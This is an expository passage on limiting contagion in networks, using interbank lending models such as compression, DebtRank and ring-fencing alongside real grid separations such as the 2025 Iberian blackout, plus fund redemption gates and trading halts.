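Haldane thought that finance had moved towards the first design. Banks had packaged pieces of many loans into new products, which made it impossible to separate one part of the system from another. Firms that had once formed distinct groups, such as savings cooperatives and investment banks, had moved into the same businesses. Haldane suggested several remedies, including cancelling offsetting claims and using central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of each trade. A central counterparty replaces many links between firms with links to a single hub, which helps only if the hub cannot fail. Haldane said that the old US separation of commercial and investment banking under the Glass-Steagall Act might be the wrong answer, or too narrow an answer, to the right question.

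The parable leaves out the main benefit of links between banks. Unlike the sub-assemblies of a watch, banks insure one another, and Haldane accepted that their connections absorb shocks within a certain range. The speech's data show that financial links among 18 countries grew roughly sixfold between 1985 and 2005, but not where the safe range ended or how much separation between banks would return the system to it.

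Haldane also described what happens when banks cut links on their own in a panic. People who stayed at home during the 2003 SARS epidemic protected others as well as themselves, but banks that kept their cash instead of lending it during the financial crisis left other banks short of funds. Some of those banks then sold assets, which pushed down prices and hurt everyone who held similar assets. An interbank loan is an exposure for the lender and a source of funds for the borrower, so cutting it in an emergency can protect the lender but endanger the borrower. The clearing rule misses this effect because it assumes that all debts fall due at the same time.

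### When cancelling debts raises risk

Banks can cut links by cancelling offsetting contracts, which traders call portfolio compression. According to Haldane, compression had reduced outstanding claims on credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, by as much as 30%. Compression leaves every bank's net position unchanged, but under Eisenberg and Noe's rule it can cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened.

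Suppose four banks, again with equity of 4 each, have a different set of debts. Bank 1 owes 10 to bank 2, bank 2 owes 10 to bank 3, and bank 3 owes 10 to bank 1. Bank 1 also owes 10 to bank 4. Compression cancels the three debts in the loop and leaves only bank 1's debt to bank 4.

If bank 1 then loses 10 on its investments, it falls 6 short. With the loop in place, banks 2 and 4 share the shortfall, lose 3 each and survive. After compression, bank 4 bears all 6 and fails. If bank 1 loses 13, the shortfall is 9, and the result reverses:

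| Debts | Other banks that fail if bank 1 loses 10 | Other banks that fail if bank 1 loses 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop in place | None | Banks 2 and 4 |
| Loop cancelled | Bank 4 | Bank 4 |

Compression causes this harm only if a bank in the loop fails while owing money to a bank outside the loop. If every bank in the loop can pay in full, cancelling the loop changes nothing for anyone else. Compression must also remove a creditor that could have absorbed its share of the loss. If the shortfall is too large for the two creditors to survive by sharing it, compression saves bank 2 from failing.

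### Losses that spread before anyone defaults

Researchers disagree about how much damage unpaid debts do by themselves. Caccioli and colleagues cite a proof that contagion adds little to a bank's probability of default under the Eisenberg-Noe rule, and studies of real interbank data in which a few failures seldom set off a chain of others. One reason is that the rule redistributes losses without adding to them. Real bankruptcies also have costs, such as legal delays and hurried sales. If bank 1's failure in the first example destroyed another 9 on top of its loss of 10, the total of 19 would exceed the four banks' joint equity, and all four would fail if they shared the loss equally.

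Losses can also spread through assets that several banks own. When one bank sells such an asset in a hurry, its price falls for the others. This can happen between banks that have never lent to one another, so cutting interbank loans does not prevent it. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (2012) finds a similar dangerous middle range in how widely banks diversify their investments.

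A third route is a fall in the value of loans that borrowers are still repaying. If a borrower becomes more likely to default, its lenders have to mark down what it owes them, which reduces their own equity. DebtRank, a measure of how much damage one bank's failure would do, includes such losses. Diem, Pichler and Thurner (2019), in *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?*, calculate it as follows:

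1. For each loan, divide its size by the lender's equity, and cap the result at 1. This is the share of its equity that the lender would lose if the borrower failed and repaid nothing.
2. Let one bank fail, which sets its distress to 1 and everyone else's to 0.
3. Raise each lender's distress by the borrower's distress times the share from step 1, up to a maximum of 1.
4. Repeat step 3 for the banks that have just become distressed. Each bank passes on its distress only once.
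5. Add up the final distress of all the other banks, weighting each by its share of total interbank lending.

Suppose bank 1 fails. It owes bank 2 an amount equal to half of bank 2's equity, and bank 2 owes bank 3 an amount equal to half of bank 3's equity. Bank 2's distress rises to 0.5 and bank 3's to 0.25, although neither has defaulted. If banks 2 and 3 each do a third of all interbank lending, the DebtRank of bank 1 is 0.5/3 + 0.25/3 = 0.25.

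### Rearranging the Austrian interbank market

Diem and colleagues asked how much rearranging interbank loans could reduce total DebtRank without changing how much each bank lends or borrows, or each lender's total exposure to risky borrowers. They used ten quarterly snapshots of the Austrian interbank market from 2006 to 2008, limited to the 70 largest banks, which held about 86% of all bank assets. The data were anonymous, so they estimated each borrower's riskiness from its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity.

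They minimised only the direct losses of each bank's lenders, because DebtRank was too cumbersome to minimise directly. Average total DebtRank still fell from 12.51 to 3.54. The share of possible links in use fell from 56% to about 4%, which left the average bank with about three links instead of 39.

Having few links was not enough to make a network safe. When the same program was run in reverse to find the most harmful arrangement, it also produced sparse networks, which used 11% of possible links and had a higher DebtRank than the real market. The paper concludes that reducing the number of links in a dense market could raise or lower systemic risk.

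The size of the improvement also depends on how one measures risk. With a variant of DebtRank in which banks can pass on distress repeatedly, the same rearrangement reduced risk by only about 15%.

Both versions assume that the first bank to fail repays nothing, which makes concentrated lending look safer. If a bank with equity of 4 lends 10 to each of three borrowers, any one of them can bring it down. If it lends all 30 to one borrower, only that borrower can. But when a troubled borrower can still repay 80%, the bank loses 2 on a loan of 10 and 6 on a loan of 30, which is more than its equity, so spreading the loans is safer. The Austrian result therefore applies more to complete write-offs than to smaller losses.

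Diem and colleagues present the rearranged network as a benchmark for monitoring the real market, not as a plan for reorganising it. Banks choose their own borrowers. The calculation assumes that new lending partners would not change any bank's probability of default and that all loans fall due together. It leaves out other links between banks, such as derivatives. Banks also have little reason to move towards the benchmark on their own. An earlier version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues shows that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network. Diem and colleagues point to a tax on transactions that add to systemic risk as one way to change these incentives.

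### A ring-fence inside a banking group

Ring-fencing legally separates a bank's retail business from its riskier activities, splitting one node into two. British law has required it since 2019 for banks with more than £25 billion in retail deposits. *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023), a Bank of England working paper, examines how this affects other banks when losses spread through marked-down loans. It cites the Basel Committee's estimate that these markdowns caused about two thirds of losses from counterparties' credit risk in the financial crisis, while actual defaults caused one third.

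In their model, the retail unit holds only outside assets, such as mortgages, and outside debts, such as deposits. The rest of the group keeps all the group's loans to and from other banks. The retail unit can no longer suffer losses from those banks, but it can still fail if its own assets lose value. Its safety therefore depends on how the group divides equity between the two parts.

If a group has assets of 100 and debts of 90, leaving aside its interbank loans for now, its equity is 10 and its leverage is 10. Suppose the retail unit gets assets of 60 and debts of 53. Its equity is then 7 and its leverage falls to 8.6. The rest of the group has assets of 40, debts of 37 and equity of 3, so its leverage rises to 13.3. Making the retail unit safer in this way necessarily makes the rest riskier. If the retail unit instead gets a larger share of the debts than of the assets, it becomes the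 more fragile part.

If a banking group lends more to other banks than it borrows from them, it has to give the retail unit a larger share of its outside assets, or a smaller share of its debts, to achieve the same reduction in leverage.

The split itself only divides the group's equity, so the total is still 10. In a network, however, other banks that lent to the group now have claims on its riskier remainder. They mark down those loans, which reduces their own equity, and their lenders mark down loans in turn. Bardoscia and Pang prove that if every group with a ring-fence makes its retail unit sufficiently safe in this way, the banking system's total equity falls or stays the same. Even a group without a ring-fence can lose equity, because the losses come from banks it is directly or indirectly exposed to.

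But if the retail units end up with high enough leverage, the remainders become safer and total equity can rise. The summary of Bardoscia and Pang's December 2025 revision gives both outcomes equal weight.

A fall in total equity does not necessarily leave the public worse off. The model omits any gain to people and firms with claims on the safer retail units, so it cannot show whether that gain would outweigh the loss. It also assumes that banks do nothing after the split. In practice, a riskier remainder could raise capital, sell assets or lend less to other banks, and a retail unit could hold safer assets than the rest of the group.

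## Real power-grid separations and what they contained

Instruments record real grid failures to the millisecond, whereas models have to assume how a failure spreads. Official investigators have reconstructed five large disturbances since 2003 in which a grid broke into separate parts. In all five, protection relays opened the lines that completed the split, because the last stage took only seconds. Parts with spare generation mostly kept their supply, while those short of power survived only if reserves and load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers) closed the gap in time.

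Four of these cascades spread mainly by a load-shift rule, in which power from lost lines shifted onto other lines and overloaded them. The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread by something closer to a threshold rule. Power plants disconnected when rising voltage reached their limits, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest.

### The Iberian blackout, second by second

An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual report on the blackout in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The panel's account depends on how grids control voltage. Reactive power, a component of alternating current that delivers no net energy, largely determines voltage (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power on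 balance and a lightly loaded line produces it, so voltage tends to rise when flows fall.

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that reduced its output or disconnected therefore did less to hold the voltage down.

In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth, first within Iberia and then between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain, including ten at 400 kilovolts (kV). Both steps also reduced the average load on the lines, which raised the voltage and added to voltage instability.

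At 12:32:00 the swings had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kV. The following times come mainly from the factual report, as the trade journal Modern Power Systems describes it. The sizes of the three main losses come from ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Small wind and solar plants in Spain lose 208 MW of output, and net demand on local grids grows by about 317 MW |
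| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20.473 | The alternating-current (AC) tie to Morocco trips because of low frequency |
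| 12:33:21.535 | Relays open the AC lines to France because the two sides are out of step |
| 12:33:23.960 | The direct-current (DC) link to France trips, and the Iberian system collapses |

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts (GW), counting the growth in net demand. That was about a tenth of its load, which Digital Substation puts at 25.6 GW. No plants had tripped in Portugal or France.

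The plants had very little margin. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, explains that Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some had protection set to act even earlier. The transformer near Granada tripped when the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, although its protection was responding to the voltage on the other side.

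### Why load shedding did not save Spain and Portugal

Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. Automatic load shedding then disconnects blocks of customers at preset frequencies until the two match again. The panel found that the Spanish and Portuguese schemes worked as designed, but they addressed a shortage of power, whereas the cascade depended on voltage.

Disconnecting customers reduced the flows on the lines and removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek argues that this raised the voltage further and caused more generators to trip, which made the frequency fall again. According to Enlit World, the Spanish government's report found only that load shedding may have contributed to the surge. Shedding can also worsen a shortage of generation by disconnecting solar panels along with the homes around them.

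Faster or larger load shedding might therefore not have stopped the cascade. In the panel's simulations, the peninsula still lost synchronism with much more inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating generators provide. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was in service at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

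The overvoltage also did not register on the official incident scale, which counts a voltage violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026).

The panel made voluntary recommendations to switch reactors automatically, keep Spain's 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, and update emergency plans so that they respond to fast voltage changes. It also recommended that load shedding avoid disconnecting local generation. Spain's grid operator has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, and in April 2026 the Spanish regulator began investigating alleged breaches by the operator and power companies. Lusa's *Iberia power blackout probe recommendations being implemented* (2026) reports that Portugal's grid operator,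 REN, said most of the measures were already in place or under way.

In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage. The main changes in Spain and the panel's advice on voltage are meant to keep plants from disconnecting and do not depend on finding a better place to cut the grid.

### Who the cut protected in 2025

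France lost about 7 MW of load and one nuclear plant tripped, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. How much the cut helped is unclear, because the overvoltage began in south-western Spain and the French grid might have withstood it anyway. Still, leaving the ties closed was unsafe, because AC grids that are out of step exchange violent surges of power, which can damage equipment or trip more lines.

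The DC link stayed in service for another 2.4 seconds because it does not need the two sides to be in step. During that time it kept exporting a fixed amount of power to France, so the order in which the ties opened added to Spain's shortage.

Portugal had no barrier to stop the failure spreading from Spain. Its wind and solar plants helped to control voltage, and Bialek notes that it had no voltage problems of its own before the Spanish failure brought down its grid. REN called the spread inevitable.

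Cutting the links between Spain and Portugal earlier would have removed about a third of Portugal's supply at once. S&P Global reports that Spain was scheduled to export 2,000 MW to Portugal, and Digital Substation puts Portugal's lost load at 5,900 MW. Portugal could have shed 2,000 MW of load and perhaps kept the rest running, but the events of that day don't show whether this would have worked.

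The ties also helped with the recovery. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco. Portugal restarted two power plants on its own and later drew on its connections with Spain. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local plants failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

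Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity of Iberia's interconnections would not have stopped the blackout or sped up the recovery, The Sun reported.

### The separation that Iberia survived

On 24 July 2021, relays opened the lines across the same border, and the peninsula's grid kept running. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021) traces the split to a wildfire in southern France beneath two parallel 400 kV circuits. The first tripped at 16:33:12 and the second at 16:35:23. The fire was the common cause of both trips, but shifting load caused the rest of the cascade. Power moved to the remaining routes and overloaded a line in western France, which tripped at 16:36:37. The two sides then fell out of step, and relays opened the remaining ties within four seconds.

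The French operator did not know about the fire, so it had not switched off the circuits or planned for their loss. After the first trip, the French and Spanish operators ordered a cut in cross-border flow from 2,500 to 1,200 MW. They had more than two minutes, but the grid split before the order took effect.

Spain was importing 2,451 MW when the disturbance began. Losing those imports caused an initial shortfall about as large as Spain's loss by 12:33:18 in 2025. Generators in Spain and Portugal supplying another 3,764 MW then disconnected, which was a larger loss than the imports. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, stresses the need to keep generators on local distribution grids from tripping in such events.

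This time load shedding worked. It disconnected 3,561 MW of demand in Spain, 680 MW in Portugal and 65 MW in the part of France that had separated with them. Pumps at pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to move water uphill, also disconnected. Frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz), fell to 48.68 Hz and then recovered. Operators reconnected the peninsula at 17:09, about half an hour after the split.

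Voltage also rose in 2021, reaching 451 kV in northern Spain a minute after the separation. That was well above Spain's 435 kV limit, but no general collapse followed. High voltage alone therefore cannot explain the 2025 blackout. The outcome also depends on how many plants disconnect at that voltage and how well the remaining plants can lower it. In 2025, Spain had only ten conventional plants providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south, where the trouble started.

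### Two splits across continental Europe

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit line, which left another line in northern Germany close to its limit. According to EPRG (2024), a slide presentation from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, staff tried to relieve the second line by connecting two busbars, the conductors that join lines inside a substation. They expected this to lower the current by 80 amperes but had not simulated it. The current rose by 67 amperes, and the line tripped.

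The cascade divided the grid into three areas. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor, reports that the western area was short of about 9,000 MW and the south-eastern area of about 800 MW, while the north-eastern area had a surplus of more than 10,000 MW. More than 15 million households lost power, mainly in the west. Within about 20 minutes, reserves and load shedding restored normal frequency in the two areas with shortages, and operators reconnected all three areas 38 minutes after the split.

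Cutting links can stop a cascade and still leave operators with problems on both sides of the cut. The area with a surplus kept its supply, but wind farms and small plants reconnected without the operators' control, which kept frequency high and severely overloaded some lines. In some other places, local distributors reconnected customers without knowing the state of the wider grid.

The split of 8 January 2021 began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, where a coupler joining two busbars overloaded and tripped at 14:04:25. The power shifted to transformers in the substation and then to neighbouring lines. After a Serbian line tripped, the two sides of the continent fell out of step, and relays opened lines from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic within 20 seconds.

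ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) found that the Croatian operator had modelled the two busbars as a single node. The coupler, like the unmapped link in the eight-node example, was therefore missing from the model that operators used for their automatic safety calculations. Control-room staff had seen alarms on the coupler for hours, but their forecasts did not predict a further overload.

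The north-west lost 5,800 MW of imports, and the south-east had a surplus of the same size. Frequency changed by 0.06 Hz per second in the north-west and by 0.3 Hz per second in the smaller south-east. France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial load under contracts that allowed this. The Nordic countries and Britain sent up to 595 MW more over DC links, which kept providing support after the AC grid split. Turkey disconnected 975 MW of generation to prevent a local blackout. Operators reconnected the two areas about an hour later, with no major loss of supply.

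### The North American blackout of 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load in eight US states and Ontario. Line trips in Ohio grew into a cascade that separated much of the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid.

The separated area had too little generation and broke into smaller islands. According to the Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces stayed in service because their generation and load were close to balance. Parts of western New York also kept their supply, while many areas around them went dark. Several cuts within seconds of one another therefore protected some areas but left others without enough power.

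The five cases compare as follows:

| Date | Where the grid split | What opened the lines | Imbalance after the split | Who lost supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2003 | North-eastern US and Ontario from the rest of the eastern grid, then into smaller islands | Relays, with no planned boundary | Shortage in the north-east, near balance in New England | Customers using 61,800 MW in eight states and Ontario |
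| 4 November 2006 | Continental Europe into west, north-east and south-east | Relays, after a mistaken switching step | West short of about 9,000 MW, south-east of about 800 MW, north-east with over 10,000 MW to spare | More than 15 million households |
| 8 January 2021 | From Romania to the Adriatic | Relays, with no planned boundary | North-west short of 5,800 MW, south-east with 5,800 MW to spare | Mainly contracted industrial users in France and Italy, about 1,700 MW |
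| 24 July 2021 | France and Spain, near the border | Relays, including a planned defence against loss of synchronism | Iberia short of about 2,450 MW at first, the rest with the same surplus | About 4,300 MW of load, nearly all in Spain and Portugal |
| 28 April 2025 | Iberia from France and Morocco | Relays against low frequency and loss of synchronism | Growing shortage in Iberia, no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe | All of mainland Spain and Portugal, and briefly a small area of France |

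### Texas and the cost of weak ties

The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show a drawback of permanent separation. Most of the state has its own AC grid, with only small DC links to its neighbours. A winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies across Texas and nearby states. Separation did not protect Texas because the cold hit both sides of the links directly, and the small links limited how much power the state could import.

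FERC and NERC, the two US bodies that oversee grid reliability, investigated the event in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021). At the worst point, the Texas operator ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. ERCOT could import only about 1,220 MW over its DC links. The neighbouring operators MISO and SPP, which belong to the large eastern grid, together imported up to about 13,000 MW. They also had to disconnect customers, but far fewer and for much less time.

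Load shedding prevented a complete collapse in Texas. The grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, more generators could have disconnected automatically.

In *Transmission Makes the Power System Resilient to Extreme Weather* (2021), Michael Goggin of the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that each extra gigawatt of ties to the south-eastern states would have kept the heat on in about 200,000 Texas homes and saved nearly $1 billion. One gigawatt is about 5% of the largest cut ERCOT ordered, so ties of several gigawatts would have reduced the outages substantially without ending them. Ties to Texas's nearest neighbours would have helped less, because those neighbours were short of power too. The estimate concerns a shortage of generation, so it does not contradict Cortinas's view that more ties would not have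 stopped the overvoltage in Spain.

### Location, speed and reserves

These cases support separating a grid along a boundary that carries little power and leaves each side able to supply itself. Such a boundary is hard to choose in advance because flows change from hour to hour. Spain was importing power from France before the 2021 split and exporting power to France before the 2025 blackout. Relays disconnected the lines across that border both times, but with different effects on the balance between supply and demand inside Spain.

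The size of each side also matters. In January 2021, the same imbalance changed the frequency five times as fast in the smaller area as in the larger one, which left the smaller area's plants and operators less time to respond. A planner who looks only at the power crossing a boundary could miss this difference.

These cascades leave too little time for most human decisions. In July 2021, operators had more than two minutes to reduce the flow and failed. In 2025, only 22 seconds passed between the loss of the Granada transformer and the start of the loss of synchronism. Even Bialek and Vahidinasab's nine-second calculation would have used up much of that time. An emergency firebreak in a cascade this fast has to be automatic or prepared by staff while the grid still looks healthy.

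Reserves also have to match the kind of failure. In July 2021, Iberia needed to balance generation and load, and disconnecting demand did that. In 2025, the peninsula also needed equipment that could quickly absorb reactive power. Counting megawatts of reserve on each side would not have revealed that need.

Like other records of real failures, these cases do not show what would have happened without the cut. Nobody can rerun the blackout of 28 April 2025 with the lines to France still connected, or with the lines to Portugal disconnected a few seconds earlier. Some of the areas that kept power might have kept it without the cut.

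Five events are too few to separate the effects of location, speed and reserves, especially since equipment and operating rules changed between them. Simulations can provide part of the missing evidence, as the panel's work on inertia and reactive power did. But simulating the Iberian cascade with a different cut would require reproducing when each plant disconnected, and investigators still do not know why many of them did. Several Spanish generating companies and local grid operators supplied poor or incomplete data, and control rooms had little information about small solar installations.

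## Financial firebreaks observed in use

Finance sometimes allows better comparisons than blackouts do, because a bank failure or a new rule may affect some institutions much more than otherwise similar ones. Such cases show that failures pass along links between banks. They also show that people who expect a link to close may hurry to use it first, a problem that power grids do not have.

### A bank fraud in Gujarat

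Some of the clearest evidence on real interbank links comes from India, where Iyer and Peydro (2011), in *Interbank Contagion at Work*, studied how the sudden failure of one large bank affected others. The figures below come from an earlier draft, *The Achilles' Heel of Interbank Markets* (Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde, 2007).

In March 2001, Madhavpura Mercantile, the largest co-operative bank in the state of Gujarat, collapsed. It had lent stockbrokers a sum equal to nearly 80% of its deposits without proper collateral, and some major brokers then defaulted. After two days of heavy withdrawals, the central bank limited withdrawals to 1,000 rupees (about $20) per account. Roughly half of the bank's deposits belonged to other banks, many of them small co-operatives that used it to send money to places where they had no branch.

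Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde measured the exposure of 142 other co-operative banks to the failed bank, as a share of their assets, and compared their deposits at the end of March and the end of December. Of the 20 banks with an exposure of more than 9.2% of assets, seven lost more than an eighth of their deposits, compared with one of the 21 banks with no exposure. After adjustment for other differences between banks, high exposure raised the chance of such a loss by 34 percentage points compared with low exposure.

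A common cause is unlikely to explain the withdrawals. Gujarat's economy grew by 9.8% that year, deposits at public-sector banks rose, and investigators found no other co-operative bank involved in the fraud. Highly exposed banks did not differ noticeably from the rest in profits, size or the interest they paid, which is evidence against the possibility that reckless banks had chosen to lend more to Madhavpura. Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde also predicted each bank's exposure from whether it lent to any other banks. Exposure predicted this way affected withdrawals, although such lending had no effect of its own.

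The losses seem to fit a threshold rule better than a contact rule. Among banks with exposures below 3.8% of assets, a somewhat larger exposure made no clear difference. The average bank's capital was 11% of its assets, so if Madhavpura repaid nothing, such a bank would lose about a third of its capital with an exposure of 3.8% and more than four fifths with an exposure of 9.2%. The damage was also greater at banks with less capital or that the regulator had already classed as weak.

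The clearing models in the previous chapter on banks leave out this reaction by depositors, who can drain a bank of cash before anyone knows how much the failed borrower will repay. Highly exposed banks lost more deposits if they had borrowed a lot from other banks, which suggests that those lenders also withdrew their money.

The central bank responded with its own firebreak, telling co-operative banks to stop placing money with one another and to withdraw existing deposits by the end of June 2002. The order seems to have had little effect in 2001, since banks that relied more on deposits from other banks did not generally lose more. The long deadline may have helped, because if every co-operative had recalled its deposits at once, the order could have spread the cash shortage it was meant to contain.

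Removing exposures would not have stopped every withdrawal, because fear can spread between banks that have no financial link. One bank with no financial link to its neighbour Madhavpura also faced a run when Madhavpura failed, although its activity returned to normal after a few days. Larger and more lasting losses in Gujarat mostly hit the banks with money at stake, so limits on large single exposures, set beforehand, would probably have reduced the damage.

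### Gates on money market funds

A money market fund pools investors' cash, lends it for short periods and lets investors withdraw on any day. Prime funds lend partly to companies and banks, while government funds hold mainly government debt. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, one prime fund had to write off Lehman debt, and within days investors withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds.

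A redemption gate is meant to interrupt a run on a fund by temporarily stopping withdrawals. Early withdrawals use up the fund's cash and can force it to sell assets cheaply, and the gate protects the investors who stay from bearing that loss.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on gates in 2014, and it took effect in October 2016. A prime fund could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2% on them, if its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its assets. Weekly liquid assets are cash, government debt and other holdings that turn into cash within a week. Below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise.

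Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that it "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem", as Li, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*.

Suppose that moving money to a government fund costs an investor 0.1% in lost interest, while staying and having to pay the maximum fee costs 2%. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of the fee is above 5%. Every withdrawal reduces the fund's liquid assets and raises that chance for everyone else, so investors who would have stayed also leave. The investors are following a threshold rule, and because the limit is published, they all watch the same number.

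At the end of 2019, the typical institutional prime fund held 42% of its assets in weekly liquid form, not far above the 30% limit. If it met withdrawals only from these assets, it would reach the limit after paying out 17% of its total assets. A fund that started at 38%, the lowest level in the industry, would reach it after paying out 11%.

### The run of March 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe and the United States, institutional prime funds, whose customers are mostly companies and other organisations, lost about 30% of their assets in the two weeks from 9 March. Li and colleagues found that outflows sped up as a fund approached the rule's 30% limit.

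Li and colleagues tested whether funds with fewer liquid assets might suffer more withdrawals in any crisis, with or without gates. In the run of 2008, before the rule existed, they found that withdrawals did not accelerate as funds' liquid assets neared 30%. They also found that the share of assets a fund could turn into cash within one day did not predict outflows. That share should matter even more to a nervous investor, but no gate depended on it.

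In *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, Cipriani and La Spada (2020) measured funds' liquid assets in the last quarter of 2019, before the run, so the withdrawals could not have lowered the figures. Institutional funds whose share of liquid assets was 10 percentage points lower lost an extra 1.1 percentage points of their assets per day during the run, or about 20 points in total.

Dollar funds based in Europe provide another comparison. They invest in much the same debts and sell almost entirely to institutions, but European law allows gates and fees at only some of them. *Preemptive Runs and the Offshore U.S. Dollar Money Market Funds Industry* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that among the offshore funds with gates, holding 10 percentage points less in liquid assets was associated with about 10 percentage points more in total outflows.

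The four groups of prime funds compare as follows:

| Funds | Gates and fees possible | Share price | Required weekly liquid assets | Outflows in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institutional | Yes | Floating | 30% | 31% by 26 March |
| Offshore, stable price | Yes | Mostly fixed | 30% | Similar to US institutional funds |
| Offshore, variable price | No | Floating | 15% | 1.3 percentage points a day lower than at stable-price offshore funds |
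| US retail | Yes | Fixed | 30% | 10% by 26 March |

Investors withdrew less from the offshore funds without gates than from the others, even though those funds were required to hold fewer liquid assets, which should have made their investors more nervous. Their floating share price does not explain this, because US institutional funds also had one and saw heavy withdrawals. However, Cipriani and La Spada could observe only nine offshore funds without gates, and unmeasured differences between the two kinds of fund may explain part of the difference in withdrawals.

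No US fund used its gate to suspend withdrawals. Only one fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total, and it did not charge a fee, but its investors kept leaving and it decided in July to close down. The prospect of a gate was therefore enough to do harm. But gates did not cause the whole run. Investors had also run from prime funds in 2008, when there were no gates, and in 2020 they withdrew from offshore funds that had none.

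### How the run reached retail investors

The 2014 reform also put households and institutions into separate prime funds, which created a standing firebreak between the two kinds of investor. Many households still withdrew their money, but they did not seem to be watching the 30% limit, since outflows from retail funds had no clear relation to the funds' liquid assets.

Cipriani and La Spada traced these withdrawals to fund families, groups of funds that one company manages. Retail funds lost 13% of their assets if their family included institutional prime funds, and 2% if it did not. During the run, an extra 10 percentage points of outflow from a family's institutional funds was followed within a week by about 3 extra points from its retail funds. Retail outflows had no such effect on institutional funds.

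The separate funds did not owe each other money. Cipriani and La Spada think households treated the institutions' withdrawals as news about the assets, because funds in one family often hold similar debts and share managers. The reform had split the investors into separate funds, but it did not stop households from drawing this inference. Most of the money went to government funds in the same family, so retail investors do not seem to have feared for the company.

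Investors withdrew more money from prime funds whose family specialised in government funds, because they could easily switch to a safer fund. For a prime fund, a safe alternative in the same family is another link through which it can lose money in a run.

The Federal Reserve ended the run by lending to banks that bought assets from prime funds, which gave the funds the cash they lacked. The lending began on 23 March, and total outflows had stopped by 26 March. Over the facility's first two weeks, daily flows at US institutional funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points. Offshore funds, which could not use the facility, recovered more slowly.

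In 2023 the SEC stopped tying money market funds' withdrawal suspensions ("gates") and fees to their level of liquid assets. Funds must now hold more liquid assets, and institutional prime funds must charge departing investors a fee when daily withdrawals are heavy. Investors can still try to leave before a fee applies, but they no longer risk losing access to their money when a fund crosses a published liquidity limit.

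### Trading halts and the pull of a known limit

Stock exchanges use a similar firebreak, the market-wide trading halt. It cuts the links between all buyers and sellers for a set time, so that one wave of selling does not immediately start another. Like the fund rule, the halt usually has a published trigger.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% stopped it for the rest of the day. The index fell through both limits on the first day. On 7 January it reached the first limit within 15 minutes of the opening, and the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening and said it had done more harm than good.

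The second fall was fast, as one would expect if investors were rushing to sell before the market closed. But the Chinese currency was also weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so prices might have fallen sharply even without a halt. Two days of trading are too little evidence to separate these explanations.

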